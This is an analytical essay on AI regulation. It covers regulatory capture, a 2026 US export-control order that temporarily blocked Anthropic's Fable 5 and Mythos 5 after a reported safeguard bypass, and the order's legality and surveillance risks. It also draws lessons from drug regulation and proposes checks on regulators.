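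### Would the biggest developers capture their regulator?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. A famous case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled what airlines could charge and who could fly between American states. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies to enter the market and approved none. Flights within California, which the board did not control, cost about half as much as flights of similar length elsewhere. In 1978 Congress voted to phase out the board's powers.

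Sceptics expect something similar in AI because the largest developers have begun to ask for oversight. Their employees published the appeal "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and in September Amodei called for a slower pace and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. According to Vesti.bg, sceptics argue that such rules would make it more expensive for smaller companies to compete. If an audit cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

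Bengio replies that a slowdown would cost the leading companies money. This is a good answer if the rule limits only the most capable models, because it holds back the leader while others catch up. It is weaker if the rule binds every developer. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies spent less on advertising and their profits rose, since they no longer had to match each other's spending. AI developers might likewise save money if they all agreed to train fewer enormous models. His reply also doesn't cover audits and licences, which can burden small rivals without slowing the leaders.

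Several kinds of evidence would help to tell a sincere request from a self-interested one:

- **Who bears the cost.** A developer seeking protection would prefer the same paperwork for everybody, or a licence that only established companies could easily get. The July text of the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on about five companies, so support for it is a fairly good sign.
- **What companies ask for in private.** The Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, notes that it is unclear how much oversight they would accept. Their attempt in October to limit what embedded evaluators may do with their findings suggests reluctance to be watched more than a plan to burden rivals.
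- **What they give up without a law.** OpenAI held back a model in September, which presumably cost it sales. Anthropic, on the other hand, has been developing models faster than before.
- **How investors react.** If news of a strict rule raises the share prices of large developers and lowers those of small ones, investors expect the rule to protect the large ones.

The last test is harder to apply than it looks. In 1982 the economists Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick applied it to cotton dust limits in American textile mills and concluded that the limits had made the companies more valuable. A later study of the same limits disputed this.

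None of these tests depends on knowing Amodei's motives, and legislators can apply some of them before they vote. If companies police themselves instead, they have more influence over their supervision than they could get by capturing a regulator. So the capture objection is mainly a reason to exempt small firms and publish what companies ask officials for.

### The block on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to give them information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked, and that Amazon's chief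 executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on Thursday. On Friday Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. According to a person familiar with Anthropic, the company then had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he ordered the company not to give any foreigner access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

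The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a working cyberweapon available and that Amodei had refused to fix it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that an unnamed official accused the company of "recklessness". Officials may also have had a reason they did not give. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that they were worried about access from China, though Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

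Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) answered that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which officials and engineers already knew about and other public models could also find. It said that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Cybersecurity specialists objected within two days. Stamos and colleagues' *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026) asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order, because it took a good tool away from defenders while Chinese open models were only months behind. Stamos, who organised the letter, used to run security at Facebook, and Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos among the letter's supporters. Not all the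 signatories wanted AI regulation, but they agreed that any rules should rest on scientific evaluations, go through a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than public safety requires.

The published evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company itself, and the government published nothing to counter it. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including a small one of its own, and found that all of them could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. The signatories made a similar claim about several rival models. Anthropic also showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, according to CEPA.

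Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office (S&P Global, 2026). However, Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot check which account is right, since CAISI may no longer publish its assessments.

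### Was the order legal?

The legal question will probably never get a clear answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks that the government had a plausible legal basis. Export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, without public consultation, and officials had used such letters to stop chip sales to China. But someone who queries a model never receives its weights, so it is unclear whether anything leaves the country. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members doubted that existing law covered it.

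Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. It points out that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. The administration might have had a better tool if, in May 2025, it had not scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled technology. A software company sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on it.

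### How the block ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. According to DW, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

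Officials can fairly claim some success. A company they trusted had warned them, the developer did not share their alarm, and a month of consultation would have been reckless if the danger had been real. They acted about as quickly as the pioneers say governments should, but they could not show that they had judged the danger correctly.

The order also did harm beyond Anthropic. A British member of parliament said hospitals in his country had been using Fable before it became unavailable, and French politicians called for AI that no foreign government could cut off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might become less open with officials about their models. That would be a serious problem, because governments depend on developers for most of what they know about the models.

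Other companies also did not learn what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment. Kessler told the House committee that they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the officially voluntary process in the June executive order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

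### Could officials use these powers against opponents?

Some people suspected that the order was a reprisal. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that allowed its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and challenged the label in court. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection, and an official told reporters that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was and how a company could remove it. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether such an order is an honest security measure or a political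 punishment.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument in the contract dispute, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But legislators wrote many of the limits on surveillance when watching people was expensive. American agencies, for example, can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Turning such records into a file on every citizen would take an enormous staff, but AI agents might do it cheaply, and much of the work could be lawful.

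Some people fear that a state with control of frontier AI could escape its own checks. In 1989 East Germany's secret police needed about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers to watch 16 million people. An operation of that size is expensive, and its staff can leak, refuse orders or change sides. A government that could give the same work to AI would depend much less on their cooperation. The intelligence explosion paper that Hinton and Bengio helped to write raises a related worry, that one institution could outthink all the others.

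Existing safeguards have sometimes worked, though late. The FBI improperly searched a database of foreign intelligence for information on Americans, including protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to a court opinion the US government released in 2023. By then the FBI had tightened its rules, and searches about Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to fewer than 60,000 in 2023. This correction was possible because the system recorded each search and people outside the FBI could read the records. A state that uses AI on its citizens would have to keep similar records of what its agents do.

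Refusing to regulate developers would not prevent this kind of abuse, because a government can buy or build AI without the power to inspect the companies. But some designs for oversight make such abuse easier. The American AI Security Act relies on the NSA, which has the expertise but also hacks foreign computers, so it would be testing tools that it might want to use. An agency without a spying mission, such as CAISI, could hold the legal power to review models and borrow NSA specialists when needed.

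### What does the record of drug regulation suggest?

A regulator can also do harm through ordinary caution. Newspapers find the victims when officials approve a dangerous drug, but nobody knows which patients a delayed drug would have saved. Economists have therefore long suspected the FDA of being too careful, and half a century of research gives some idea of the harms and benefits of its caution.

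In 1973 Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to 16 after Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring proof that drugs worked. He calculated that patients lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. He probably blamed the law for too much of the decline. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, though the decline was smaller than in the United States. The law also had considerable benefits. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had approved before 1962 and judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

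More recent work suggests that a regulator can approve drugs faster without making them much less safe. The fees Congress introduced in 1992 paid for more FDA reviewers and came with deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker approval had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that officials approved an unusual number of drugs just before a deadline, and that those drugs more often turned out to have safety problems. A deadline is therefore dangerous if an agency has too few people to meet it, as an American AI regulator might.

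The right amount of caution also varies. American drug trials usually allow at most a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does nothing. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that a limit of roughly 25 per cent would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, because those patients lose little by trying a useless drug. An AI regulator could likewise be lenient with a tool that helps translators, but strict with agents that can copy themselves.

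These studies measure harms that researchers can count afterwards, so they can't show how much caution a risk of extinction deserves. They are much more relevant to decisions like the one on Fable, where people lost a useful product to avoid a danger that officials had not publicly described.

AI models can outgrow a rule in the year or so that officials need to write it, a difficulty the FDA does not have. A safety rule can also create a new weakness. The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* takes this idea to an extreme. A more modest worry is that a hacker who took control of a mandatory shutdown mechanism could cut off hospitals and banks. Companies can already shut down their own models, as Anthropic did in June, so a law would mostly need to make sure they secure the mechanism.

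### Which safeguards would slow a government down?

The table lists the main safeguards on a regulator, what each might have changed in June, and how long officials would have to wait before acting.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it might have changed in June | Delay before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court review | Weak legal grounds, personal motives | A judge could have asked for the evidence | None if review comes afterwards |
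| Published reasons | Secrecy and favouritism | Other developers would have known what to fix | Hours |
| Expiry date | Restrictions that outlast the danger | Lutnick would have had to justify an extension | None |
| Legislative oversight | Misuse over months or years | Little, since the hearing came after the order had ended | None |
| Separating testing from promotion | Findings that suit the industry or the government | CAISI's findings might have carried more weight | Little if testers already have access |
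| Several overseers | Capture or misuse of a single body | A second body could have objected | Possibly weeks if all must agree |

Most of these do not have to slow down an emergency order, because they can take effect once it is in force. An American judge can already issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under that rule, the June order would have run out on 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax it. By then he would have had to show a judge what the danger was.

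Secrecy is a poor reason to deny court review, because the Commerce Department's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) already sets rules to protect classified evidence when a court reviews an export decision. The larger obstacle is that Congress exempted export controls from most of the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Moloney (2025) finds that the department's decisions to blacklist foreign companies often lack transparency, take a long time and face limited review by judges. An AI law could give developers a normal right to appeal orders while keeping those orders in force until a judge decides.

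Legislators need to know whom to question. A Senate letter of 3 August on access to AI models, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), is addressed to six people, including the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff. Legislators also have influence when a power expires unless they renew it. In 2024 Congress renewed the law behind the FBI's searches for only two years, and tightened the rules on searching for Americans as part of the deal.

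The United States learned from nuclear power to separate testing from promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote the industry and keep it safe, and critics thought it neglected safety. In 1974 Congress split it up and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CAISI faces a similar conflict, because it sits in a department that promotes American business. Creating a separate agency would cost some money and cause a year or two of disruption, but the agency need not be any slower once it existed.

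Writing the standards is the slowest part, because a normal American rule-making, with public consultation, often takes more than a year. Anthropic has proposed a standard that officials could adopt in advance. It scores a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A company should not write the test for its own product, but officials could have used a similar one to explain the June order in a page. Congress could set the procedure and the right of appeal in law, and let technical staff update the scores as models change.

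Having several overseers protects best against capture, since a company or a president would have to win over all of them, but they are slower if each can block the others. One solution is to let any of them order a short stop and require a second to agree to extend it. A mistaken official could then set a developer back a week or two, which matters when rivals are only months behind, but if the official was right, the model would already be off while the second overseer decided.
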